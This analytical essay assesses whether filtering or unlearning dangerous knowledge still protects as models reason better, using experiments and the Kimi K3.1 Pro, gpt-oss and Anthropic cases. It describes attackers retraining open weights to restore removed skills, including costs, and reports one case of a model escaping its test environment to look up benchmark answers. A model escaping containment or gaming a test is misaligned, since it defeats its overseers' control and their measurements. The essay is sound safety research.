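Most of what a filter deletes comes from public web pages, which an agent with a search tool can often find again. Removal therefore protects most against such an agent when the source pages have disappeared or are blocked. A company can block certain pages for a model it runs on its own servers, but people who download an open-weight model choose their own search tools.

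## How to measure rederivation as ability grows

A test of the forum argument must vary reasoning ability while holding knowledge fixed, and none of the experiments described so far does this. Researchers could run such a test on a harmless topic, and have already tried most of its components separately.

### The ideal comparison

The experiment would vary three things:

- Reasoning ability, at three or more levels.
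- Knowledge. At each level, one model learns a harmless body of knowledge and its twin doesn't.
- Help. Each model takes the test alone, with documents, with tools such as a program interpreter, and with both.

Three levels of reasoning, two versions and four kinds of help give 24 combinations. Testing all of them, which is called a factorial design, shows whether the factors interact, for example whether documents help a strong reasoner more than a weak one.

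The test should vary how well the models reason while keeping the facts they know fixed. One way is to have the same two models write no reasoning, one page or twenty pages before they answer. Another is to train copies of both on mathematics problems unrelated to the removed subject. The test can also vary model size, but size is a poor substitute for reasoning ability because larger models also know more.

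The quantity to report is the recovery share. If U is the unfiltered model's score, F its filtered twin's score under the same conditions, and c the score from guessing, then

recovery share = (F − c) / (U − c)

The share is 0 if the filtered model does no better than guessing and 1 if it matches its twin. In the simple model described earlier, the share equals r^m when guessing never succeeds, because g, the AI's competence at the rest of the task, cancels out.

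In this invented example, guessing scores 10%.

| Reasoning | Help | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 40% | 13% | 27 points | 10% |
| Middle | None | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 20% |
| High | None | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 50% |
| Low | Documents | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 50% |
| Middle | Documents | 70% | 52% | 18 points | 70% |
| High | Documents | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 90% |

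Without documents, the gap is 40 points at both the middle and high levels, but the recovery share rises from 20% to 50%. A developer who tracked only the gap would miss that the filtered model's score more than doubled. Only the rows without documents measure rederivation, since a model with documents may read the answer in them.

The recovery share is unreliable when the filtered model scores close to guessing. With 400 questions, a score of 13% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true recovery share in the first row could be anything from zero to about 21%, even if the other two numbers were exact.

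### Removing a known result

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model unlearn a scientific result and then asking it to find the result again. The test is meant to show whether AI can make discoveries, but it would also measure rederivation after removal. Along with the result, the researcher removes what Yang calls the forget-closure: paraphrases of the result, intermediate results that imply it, and chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. After checking for leaks, the researcher gives the model some permitted axioms and tools. The researcher then uses a proof checker or a hidden set of program tests to verify whether the model has succeeded.

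Taken literally, the forget-closure includes too much, because it contains every axiom used to prove the theorem. Yang lets the model keep the axioms, but someone still has to decide which intermediate results count as basic, and that decision largely sets the difficulty. The model needs only one easy step if it keeps the last intermediate result, but it may have to rederive a whole field if it keeps only the axioms. A study of ability could remove more and more of the closure and record how far back each model can start and still derive the theorem.

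Yang ran no experiments, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned his proposal into an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They removed 20 well-known algorithms from three open-weight models, one at a time, by rewarding readable answers that didn't reveal the algorithm. They then gave each model programming problems with a time limit that called for an efficient method. The model could run its code, and a second copy of the model commented on failed attempts. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels. The table shows the average success rate.

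| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The two Qwen models are the same size and from the same family, but only the Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers. Comparing them therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than the earlier comparisons did. Without hints, the Thinking version succeeded more than four times as often as the other.

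Part of that advantage comes from being better at programming. A step-by-step hint provides the algorithm, so the model only has to turn it into code. Dividing the first column by the last therefore roughly corrects for programming skill. The result is 14% for the Instruct version and 42% for the Thinking version, still a threefold difference. For Gemma, which has three times as many parameters, it is 48%.

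The difference could still come from the models recalling knowledge that unlearning left behind. They revealed nothing about the algorithm in 90% to 96% of their answers to test questions, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee removal. In a separate test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only stopped four reasoning models from writing the algorithm's name. Success fell by 23 percentage points on average, so these models apparently rely on the name to recall the method. Longer reasoning may therefore have helped the models recall the algorithm, as the *ShadowBench* results suggested.

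Recovery depended heavily on difficulty. Without a hint, every model failed to recover the same nine of the 20 algorithms, including the string-matching method that Yang had suggested as a pilot. Of the 12 algorithms with easier ratings on a programming site, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the six harder ones were. Comments on failed attempts helped the Thinking model finish ideas it already had, raising its success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but it still recovered only half of the algorithms.

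Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the models could reinvent, because any leftover knowledge would raise it. But unlearning can also lower the rate by damaging the model's reasoning. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one algorithm and to 53% after another. It failed to recover either algorithm without the step-by-step hint. The Thinking model also failed to recover these two, though its mathematics suffered little damage, so damage probably isn't the whole explanation.

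### Training on text from before a cut-off date

A model that has read only old text can't have memorised later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No published result comes close to that, but several groups have trained models on only old text that are large enough for simpler tests.

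Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. In one test, they gave pairs of such models a few example programs in Python, which didn't exist in 1930, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily as training computation increased.

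Every correct program from the historical models was either one simple line or a small change to an example. One model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. The improvement with scale is evidence that larger models make better use of a few examples of an unfamiliar skill. It is weak evidence about rederivation without help, since the prompt showed what a program looks like.

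Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared it with four other historical models. The science columns show accuracy on multiple-choice school questions, where guessing scores about 25%. The last two columns cover events before and after each model's cut-off. They show the percentage of events about which the model gave correct information, whether or not it also gave the right year.

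| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier science | Harder science | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 33.9% | 22.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
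| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Larger models generally did better at science, but the largest also had the most training text and the latest cut-off. Many of the questions need no modern knowledge, so the scores reflect general ability more than rediscovery.

The last column shows that knowledge of later events rises with model size. This would happen if larger models could predict history, but Luo and colleagues trace it to modern text in the training data. They found that the catalogue sometimes dated journals by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. Two such volumes explain TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The smaller models may have been trained on similar leaked text without being able to recall it. Better recall of leaked text in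 stronger models can therefore look much like better rederivation.

Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude models as judges and conversation partners when they taught talkie to chat, and they concede that this gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues limited each of their model's training answers to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words. A study that trains filtered models to reason would need similar precautions, because the reasoning examples could reintroduce the removed subject.

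A historical model also differs from its modern twin in many ways besides its knowledge of later events. Levine and colleagues found that training on machine-scanned old books gives only about 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions of the same books, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Removing test questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved talkie's disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in older prose, the lead of a modern 4-billion-parameter model over TypewriterLM shrank from 30 points to 14.

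Changing the test format can reverse a result. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to suitable answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers. A study of rederivation should therefore use both kinds of test, since a filtered model might rank a correct idea highly without ever proposing it.

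A version that requires no new training uses the cut-off dates of ordinary models. *InquiTree* (2026) tested models on scientific papers from before and after their training data ended, and all but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later ones. However, some of the cut-off dates are estimates, and the later papers may simply be harder. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1914 doesn't work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this produces convincing period text, and some models answered that they weren't familiar with a topic "as of 1914".

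A historical model that rederives a discovery can provide striking evidence, because its developers also removed a whole century of related ideas. Failure would be harder to interpret for the same reason. A model filtered for one modern subject keeps all the neighbouring sciences, so it might rederive much more than a historical model.

### Invented worlds

Researchers can rule out prior knowledge most convincingly by testing models on an invented subject. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds parallel sets of documents and tasks, one about the real world and one about an invented world. A model can draw on facts it already knows only in the real-world set. Performance gaps between the two sets remained even when models could search for the relevant pages or received them directly, which suggests that access to documents doesn't fully replace stored knowledge.

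*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does something similar with invented physics. The study was preregistered, and people audited the verdicts of the models that graded the answers. Both precautions would help in a study of rederivation, where a grader has to decide whether an unusual derivation is right.

An experiment on knowledge removal could use an invented chemistry with twenty laws and a few hundred substances. Researchers would train one model on the complete textbook and an otherwise identical model on a copy missing one chapter, such as the one on dyes. Some facts about dyes follow from the laws in the other chapters, in one to twenty steps. Others, such as the dyes' names, are arbitrary. Because the researchers would know which facts are derivable and how many steps each one takes, they could measure whether better reasoning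 helps most with long derivations. Tests on real-world subjects have mostly used short derivations.

The arbitrary facts can reveal leaks because a model that wasn't trained on the chapter should do no better on them than guessing. Suppose guessing scores 10%, and the filtered model scores 28% on arbitrary facts and 46% on derivable ones. The earlier formula for separating exposure, deduction and guessing then gives a 20% chance that a fact leaked and a 25% chance that the model can deduce a fact that didn't leak. Ignoring the leak would raise the estimated chance of deduction to 40%. The correction assumes that both kinds of fact leak equally often.

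An invented world is much tidier than a real science because its laws have no exceptions unless someone writes them in, and its textbook contains no errors or disputes. A high recovery share there would show that a model can carry out long derivations from clean premises, which may be much easier than rebuilding part of biology from thousands of conflicting papers. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how long a filter will protect a dangerous subject.

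### Confounds and controls

Leakage is the most serious problem for experiments that use unlearning. A useful test is to train the model further on something else. If it quickly regains the removed subject, it almost certainly never lost it. Marosi and Antal did this with chess models, some of which had never learned to respond to check and others of which had unlearned it by gradient ascent. They trained both groups further without any examples of replies to check. Of the probability the unlearned models assigned to either legal escapes or moves that left the king in danger, 81% to 91% went to legal escapes within 12 training steps. In the models that had never learned the skill, that share moved by less than three percentage points.

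Mislabelled training data causes leakage in filtered models too. Besides checking a sample by hand, researchers can add known amounts of the removed material back to the training data, train a model with each amount, and measure how the recovery share changes. If a small amount raises the share sharply, an undetected leak of similar size could explain the original result. They should repeat this at each level of ability, because stronger models may extract more from the same leak.

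Measuring the probability a model assigns to text about later events is a weaker check. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, found that this probability fell gradually, starting before the cut-off. It also fell in models of older text that had no such cut-off.

Models that reason better may also be better at guessing the answers to multiple-choice questions, by eliminating implausible options or working out which answer the author probably intended. If researchers use a single guessing rate, c, for all models, they will count this skill as rederivation. They should instead measure c separately at each level of reasoning by showing the model the options without the question, or ask for written answers.

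Ceiling effects can hide differences between models. If the filtered and unfiltered twins both score 98%, the recovery share is close to 1, but the unfiltered model might do much better on harder questions. The test needs enough hard questions to keep the best unfiltered model well below a perfect score.

Scores near the bottom are also misleading. Marosi and Antal compared models whose scores on a withheld skill were still close to those of models that had never been taught it. These scores correctly predicted which of two models would need less data to learn the skill in 53% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. How well a fully trained model did at the same stage of general progress predicted 85% of pairs correctly. A filtered model that scores near the bottom may therefore be close to success or far from it. Partial hints, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, can help show which.

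Researchers can test the same pair of models with different lengths of reasoning, which avoids the many differences between model generations but covers a narrower range of ability. If they must compare separate models, they can match them on general progress, as Marosi and Antal did using background loss.

Marosi and Antal also controlled for the possibility that advanced models learn anything faster. They made up a false rule by shuffling the labels of the correct replies to a check. Models learning from scratch needed almost the same amount of data for the true rule and the shuffled one. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the shuffled rule, so their knowledge of chess had specifically prepared them for the true one. An experiment with documents could include a similar control by giving some models a textbook chapter that contradicts the laws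 in the other chapters.

A test meant to measure derivation can also reward recall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could tell which of two proposals reinterpreted existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained with the aether. Across three historical episodes and two constructed ones, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the names in place, but in only 48% when every name was replaced. Guessing would score 50%.

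Renaming the symbols isn't always enough to disguise a problem. In that experiment, the model still got the relativity episode right every time because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called. Researchers can catch such cases by asking the model to identify the source of each disguised problem and dropping any whose source it identifies.

### What it would cost

Training small models is cheap. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* estimates that its model of books from 1880 to 1914, which is about as capable as GPT-2, would have cost $1,440 to train at commercial rates. Larger models cost more, and we can roughly estimate how much from Maiwald and colleagues' retraining costs, which work out at about $3.30 per exaFLOP.

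At that price, training one 1.8-billion-parameter model by the standard recipe costs about $1,300. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model at that size, plus a pair at half the size and a pair at a quarter, would cost about $3,500, or $10,500 if each model is trained three times to estimate chance variation. But models this small reason poorly, so the study might find no rederivation in any of them. A pair like O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost about $150,000.

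Using an invented subject avoids most of this expense because existing models already lack the knowledge. Researchers could take an open-weight reasoning model with 8 billion parameters and train one copy on 100 million tokens about the invented chemistry, and another on the same material with one chapter removed. Each run would cost less than $20. Training both versions at three levels of reasoning, with five repeats of each, would cost about $500 in training computation. The same design would cost about $2,000 with a 32-billion-parameter model.

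However, a model may store facts learned in a short period of extra training differently from facts learned throughout pretraining. The researchers would also have to write the chemistry, generate many varied texts about it and check the answers by hand, and their time would probably cost much more than the computing.

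## Removal in released models

Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models far larger than those in these experiments. Moonshot, a Chinese company, compared its model with a version trained without the removal. OpenAI retrained its open-weight models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. An Anthropic employee explained why the company found its filtering trials disappointing.

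### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 23 October 2026. It published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error), but kept general coding material. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

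*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how the model learned to find and exploit software flaws. The model steadily improved at this as Moonshot increased post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content scattered through the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It then removed such material from both the reinforcement learning and the mid-training data.

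Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. The table combines scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from a Chinese news report by IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The last column is an inference from the scores.

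| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, another open model | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the released model still had about 89% of the success rate of the version without removal, and it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The success rate matters more for misuse, because an attacker who fails with one flaw can try another.

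All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, which would make the 9.5-point difference two tasks. The released version of K3.1 Pro, with the removal, failed four times, and the version without it failed twice. If removal had no effect and these six failures were split between the versions at random, the released version would get at least four of them about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that removal reduced the skill at all, although one would expect a small reduction.

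Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would succeed about 54% of the time on a single attempt, and one that solves 81.0% would succeed about 42% of the time, a gap of about 12 points.

### Why most of the skill survived

Moonshot started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, which was enough to solve a third of the tasks. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. Moonshot's result is therefore a poor guide to how well filtering from the start would work.

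The skills Moonshot chose to keep probably also matter a great deal. Finding a flaw requires reading code closely and working out how a program behaves, which programmers do all the time for harmless reasons. The model can also run the program to check each guess. In the simple model of refilling, this means it can retry each missing piece until it gets it right, which is the case where removal should be weakest. The test also supplied some of the missing information through the source code and the hint.

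A single pair of models can't show how much each of these explanations contributes. It also can't show whether removal protects less as models improve, because K3 has no filtered twin. Moonshot could investigate this fairly cheaply by testing copies of both versions of K3.1 Pro saved partway through post-training. If the released version's success rate rose as a fraction of the other version's over the course of training, that would support the forum argument.

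The filter may also be at fault. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data or the computation. Outsiders don't know how much material Moonshot removed or how it identified that material, so they can't tell whether 9.5 points is close to the most that filtering can achieve or the result of a careless filter.

Moonshot also tested the released model on two other sets of exploit tasks. IT之家 gives these scores:

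| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15.0% |

These scores are consistent with Moonshot's claim that the model trails the best closed models. However, Maier points out that the announcement takes its competitor figures from a mixture of public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. An ExploitGym score for the version without the removal would be especially useful. The released model solves only a fifth of those tasks, so the test could reveal a large difference between the versions. On the internal test, both versions score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference.

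Nobody seems to have published an independent cyber test of K3.1 Pro. The model ranks first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, but that ranking is based on real users' sessions with AI agents and measures general usefulness.

The UK AI Security Institute and the AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency, did test the predecessor, K3. NIST reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

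An agent can also get around a gap in its knowledge by searching online. According to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers on the internet. A test of knowledge removal has to prevent this, particularly when it uses flaws that already have public write-ups.

### Removal measured as delay

The importance of losing 9.5 points depends on how quickly models are improving. Rathi and Radford convert a difference in loss into computation, and a difference in test scores can be converted into time in much the same way. The delay is the time that general progress takes to win back the lost points:

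delay = points lost to removal / points gained per day without removal

For example, if removal lowers a model's test score by 10 points and unfiltered models gain 5 points a month, the delay is two months. If unfiltered models improve twice as fast, the same 10-point drop results in a delay of only one month. Removal can therefore protect for less time as AI advances, even if it lowers test scores by as much as before.

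The calculation requires dated scores on the same test from at least two models without the removal. K3 and the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro provide a rough pair. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and K3.1 Pro followed 99 days later. In that time the score rose by 57.2 points, or about 0.58 points a day. At that rate, progress would win back 9.5 points in

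9.5 / 0.58 ≈ 16 days

Using the weights' release dates instead changes the delay only slightly, to 17 days. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), about 101 days before K3.1 Pro's.

A constant gain in points is a doubtful assumption near the top of a test, where the remaining tasks are usually the hardest. An alternative is to assume that the odds of success grow by a constant percentage each day. K3 solved 7 tasks and failed 14, so its odds were 0.5. The odds were 17/4, or 4.25, for the released version of K3.1 Pro and 19/2, or 9.5, for the version without the removal. This gives

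delay = 99 × ln(9.5 / 4.25) / ln(9.5 / 0.5) ≈ 27 days

The two methods give delays between two and four weeks, but both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few tasks. The first method would give 8 days if removal had reduced the number of tasks solved by one instead of two, and 33 days if it had reduced the number by four.

K3 may also be a poor starting point. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot trained it largely on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so those answers would contain little about hacking. An American official has accused Moonshot of copying a Claude model in this way, but the explanation remains a conjecture. If it is correct, K3 was in effect already filtered, and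 part of the rise over the 99 days came from making up for an unusual weakness. If K3 had solved 12 tasks, as GLM-5.3 did, the gain would have been 7 tasks instead of 12, and the first method would give a delay of 28 days.

Moonshot says the released K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, though Maier points out that outsiders can't check this. A delay of two to four weeks is less than a third of three months, so if both figures are right, most of the lag behind closed models has causes other than the removal.

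Moonshot argues that hacking ability should spread gradually, and a few extra weeks could still help software companies fix flaws before attackers have a freely available tool for exploiting them. But attackers can use any open model, and by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro. Removal kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best open model on this test, but it couldn't delay a level of ability that another company had already released. One developer's filter delays attackers only a little unless its competitors filter their models too.

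### OpenAI's worst-case retraining

Moonshot's comparison leaves out attackers who retrain the model. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so retraining it on 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used, would take about 190 exaFLOPs. That would cost roughly $600 at the price Maiwald and colleagues paid for computing. The real cost would be higher, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision and the attacker would have to rent many machines at once to hold them, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

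OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, then carried out this kind of attack on them before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the attack, called malicious fine-tuning, which aimed to make the models as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the models on them by reinforcement learning with access to web browsing. For hacking, it trained them on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

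The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a more demanding test than Moonshot's because it combines relearning with a search tool, much like the combined attack that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. It measures how capable the resulting model is, which is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to release a model's weights.

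The retrained gpt-oss models' low score is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss carried limited risk at the time, but it doesn't measure how much protection filtering provided. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models, not with an otherwise identical gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data. The retrained models may have scored below o3 because filtering left them with less to build on, or because they were weaker models to begin with.

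The conclusion may also become outdated, since the weights stay available while search tools and retraining methods improve. A later attacker could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025. If researchers repeated the attack on the same weights every year with the best methods available, comparing the results with o3 would show some of this change.

### Anthropic's trials of filtering

Anthropic looked into filtering for its closed models and decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse prevention there, explained the decision in a post on X in January 2026. He granted that filtering offers protection that is hard to get in other ways, since an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights if the model contains little knowledge of a dangerous subject.

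But Wei wrote that when Anthropic removed only information directly related to such weapons, the effect on the model's abilities in those areas was relatively small. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved filtering, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful for science. He also worried about models that can look things up. Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for misuse and that the company can update when new jailbreaks appear.

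Wei's description of narrow filtering is consistent with the fall of only 2.9 points that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2025. The effect could be small because a strong model can rebuild specialised knowledge from general science, as argued on the forum, because the filter missed a lot of text, or because the test mostly measured ordinary laboratory knowledge that a narrow filter leaves in place. Wei gave no scores and didn't describe the filters, the tests or the size of the models, so his account gives no way to distinguish between these explanations.

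One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* raised similar points in reply. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of forbidden terms or several stages of filtering, whether it had tested agents or only asked textbook questions, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In his team's work, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. These results suggest the trade-off may be less severe than Wei feared, but the team used small models and tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of usefulness to a working scientist.

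His other suggestion was to train two versions of a model. Almost everyone would use a filtered version, which might cover biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The company would then train a copy further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Scientists could still use the advanced knowledge, and fewer people could misuse it, but the company would have to check its users and protect the second set of weights from theft. Developers of open-weight models could release the filtered version but would have to keep the other one on their own servers.

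## What developers and researchers expect

In his January 2026 post, Wei also expected filtering against chemical and biological weapons to become brittle as models get better at doing their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. He added that Anthropic had tried filtering "this kind of data" too, but it gave too little assurance against misuse. He gave no date or measurement for his forecast. The forecast is about models looking things up, so it could come true even if they never get better at deducing what a filter removed. He limited it to these weapons. He thought the tradeoff might be different for other threats, and he wouldn't rule out filtering papers on how to control AI systems.

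A reader on LessWrong took Wei's point further, arguing that an agent could search for the missing knowledge and reason about what it found even if the filter were perfect, meaning that it worked at any model size, resisted retraining and damaged nothing else. To prevent that, the reader argued, a company would have to train the model not to do it or have a monitor step in, and a company that could do either wouldn't need the filter.

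This is convincing only if the other safeguard almost never fails. Suppose an unfiltered agent succeeds at a harmful task 50% of the time, a filtered agent with a search tool succeeds 20% of the time, and a monitor stops 90% of attempts. With the monitor alone, the agent succeeds 5% of the time. Adding the filter lowers that to 2%, if the two safeguards fail independently. These numbers are invented, but they show that an imperfect filter can still be worth adding to an imperfect monitor.

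### Why O'Brien changed his mind

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues called data filtering a promising layer of defence for open-weight models. After Wei's post, O'Brien questioned Anthropic's trials and wanted more evidence before anyone became more or less confident in filtering. By autumn 2026 he was pessimistic, writing that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

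His explanation rests partly on the experience with AI agents described earlier, which convinced him that a model can help even an attacker who already has a search tool. He didn't report a new experiment. He also now thinks *Deep Ignorance* dwelt too much on what filtering achieved and should have stressed that filtering is insufficient once the weights are public. The paper's experiments had already shown that attackers could retrain a filtered model or give it the missing documents. In his view, a robust solution would leave a model unable to learn the dangerous knowledge or to reason about it when it appears in the prompt. He thinks this requires new science, and that scaling up known techniques won't be enough.

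These are good reasons to expect filtered models to become more dangerous, but weaker reasons to expect filtering to prevent less harm, because better agents help an attacker whether or not the developer filtered the training data. The difference in danger between filtered and unfiltered models shrinks only if filtered agents become good at obtaining the knowledge they lack, and O'Brien's experience of automating his own experiments doesn't test that.

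Some readers doubted that any company was making the mistake he warned about. One had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. A reply mentioned Moonshot, whose weak results with Kimi K3.1 Pro still led to a headline about curbing the model's hacking ability.

### Argument or evidence

Readers on the same forum had already argued in January about whether there was evidence that removal protects less as models reason better. One found it plausible that filtering would matter less as models generalise better, since they could infer what was removed from what they still know. Another agreed that this was plausible but saw no evidence for it. Chen and colleagues had published Anthropic's result in favour of filtering only five months earlier, and the sceptic thought the company was more likely to have switched to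 cheaper methods than to have found the opposite result so soon. The sceptic also noticed that Wei wrote about what Anthropic "expected" and what further progress "likely would have required", which sounded like predictions about experiments nobody had run.

A third reader replied that there was plenty of evidence, because on LessWrong a good argument for a claim counts as evidence for it. The reader is right that a good argument makes a claim more probable, but didn't say by how much. If someone starts at 50% confidence, and an argument this persuasive is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, hearing it should raise their confidence to 67%. An experimental result 20 times as likely if the claim is true would raise it to 95%. Plausible arguments about AI are easy to produce on both sides, so this one is probably only modest evidence.

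The thread included one factual claim about a large model. A commenter said that Anthropic filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the level of risk at which the company requires stronger safeguards, but couldn't conclude that it had succeeded. The commenter gave no scores. Even if the claim is accurate, it covers one filter on one model, so it can't show whether filtering protects less as models reason better.

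O'Brien also asked how much neighbouring knowledge Anthropic's models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic tried to restore the harmless part of that knowledge with further training on safe material. Wei's claim that effective filtering would make models much less useful for science depends on the answers. O'Brien said that two research groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to measure how filtering scales but lacked the computing power.

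Even before Wei's post, O'Brien wrote in his 2025 notes that he found it hard to reconcile positive findings from his own team and Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that some of the disagreement may come from differences in what was filtered. Filtering a whole scientific or engineering domain seems to keep a model ignorant of it, while filtering a niche topic does not. If so, a developer could wrongly attribute the failure of a narrow filter to a stronger model.

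### Learning from a few stray examples

Rathi and Radford found that filtering slows larger models more, but in February 2026 they acknowledged that the trend might be U-shaped. A filtered model would then fall further behind an unfiltered one as both grow, until it became capable enough to start catching up. It might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter, or from a few in its prompt, perhaps supplied by a search tool. They had not measured such a reversal, and called for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

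Rathi and Radford recall an early example of a model learning from stray text. Radford and other researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French. The model picked up some basic French, which the researchers could bring out with suitable prompts. French is an easy case because it shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, and the stray phrases often came with an English explanation.

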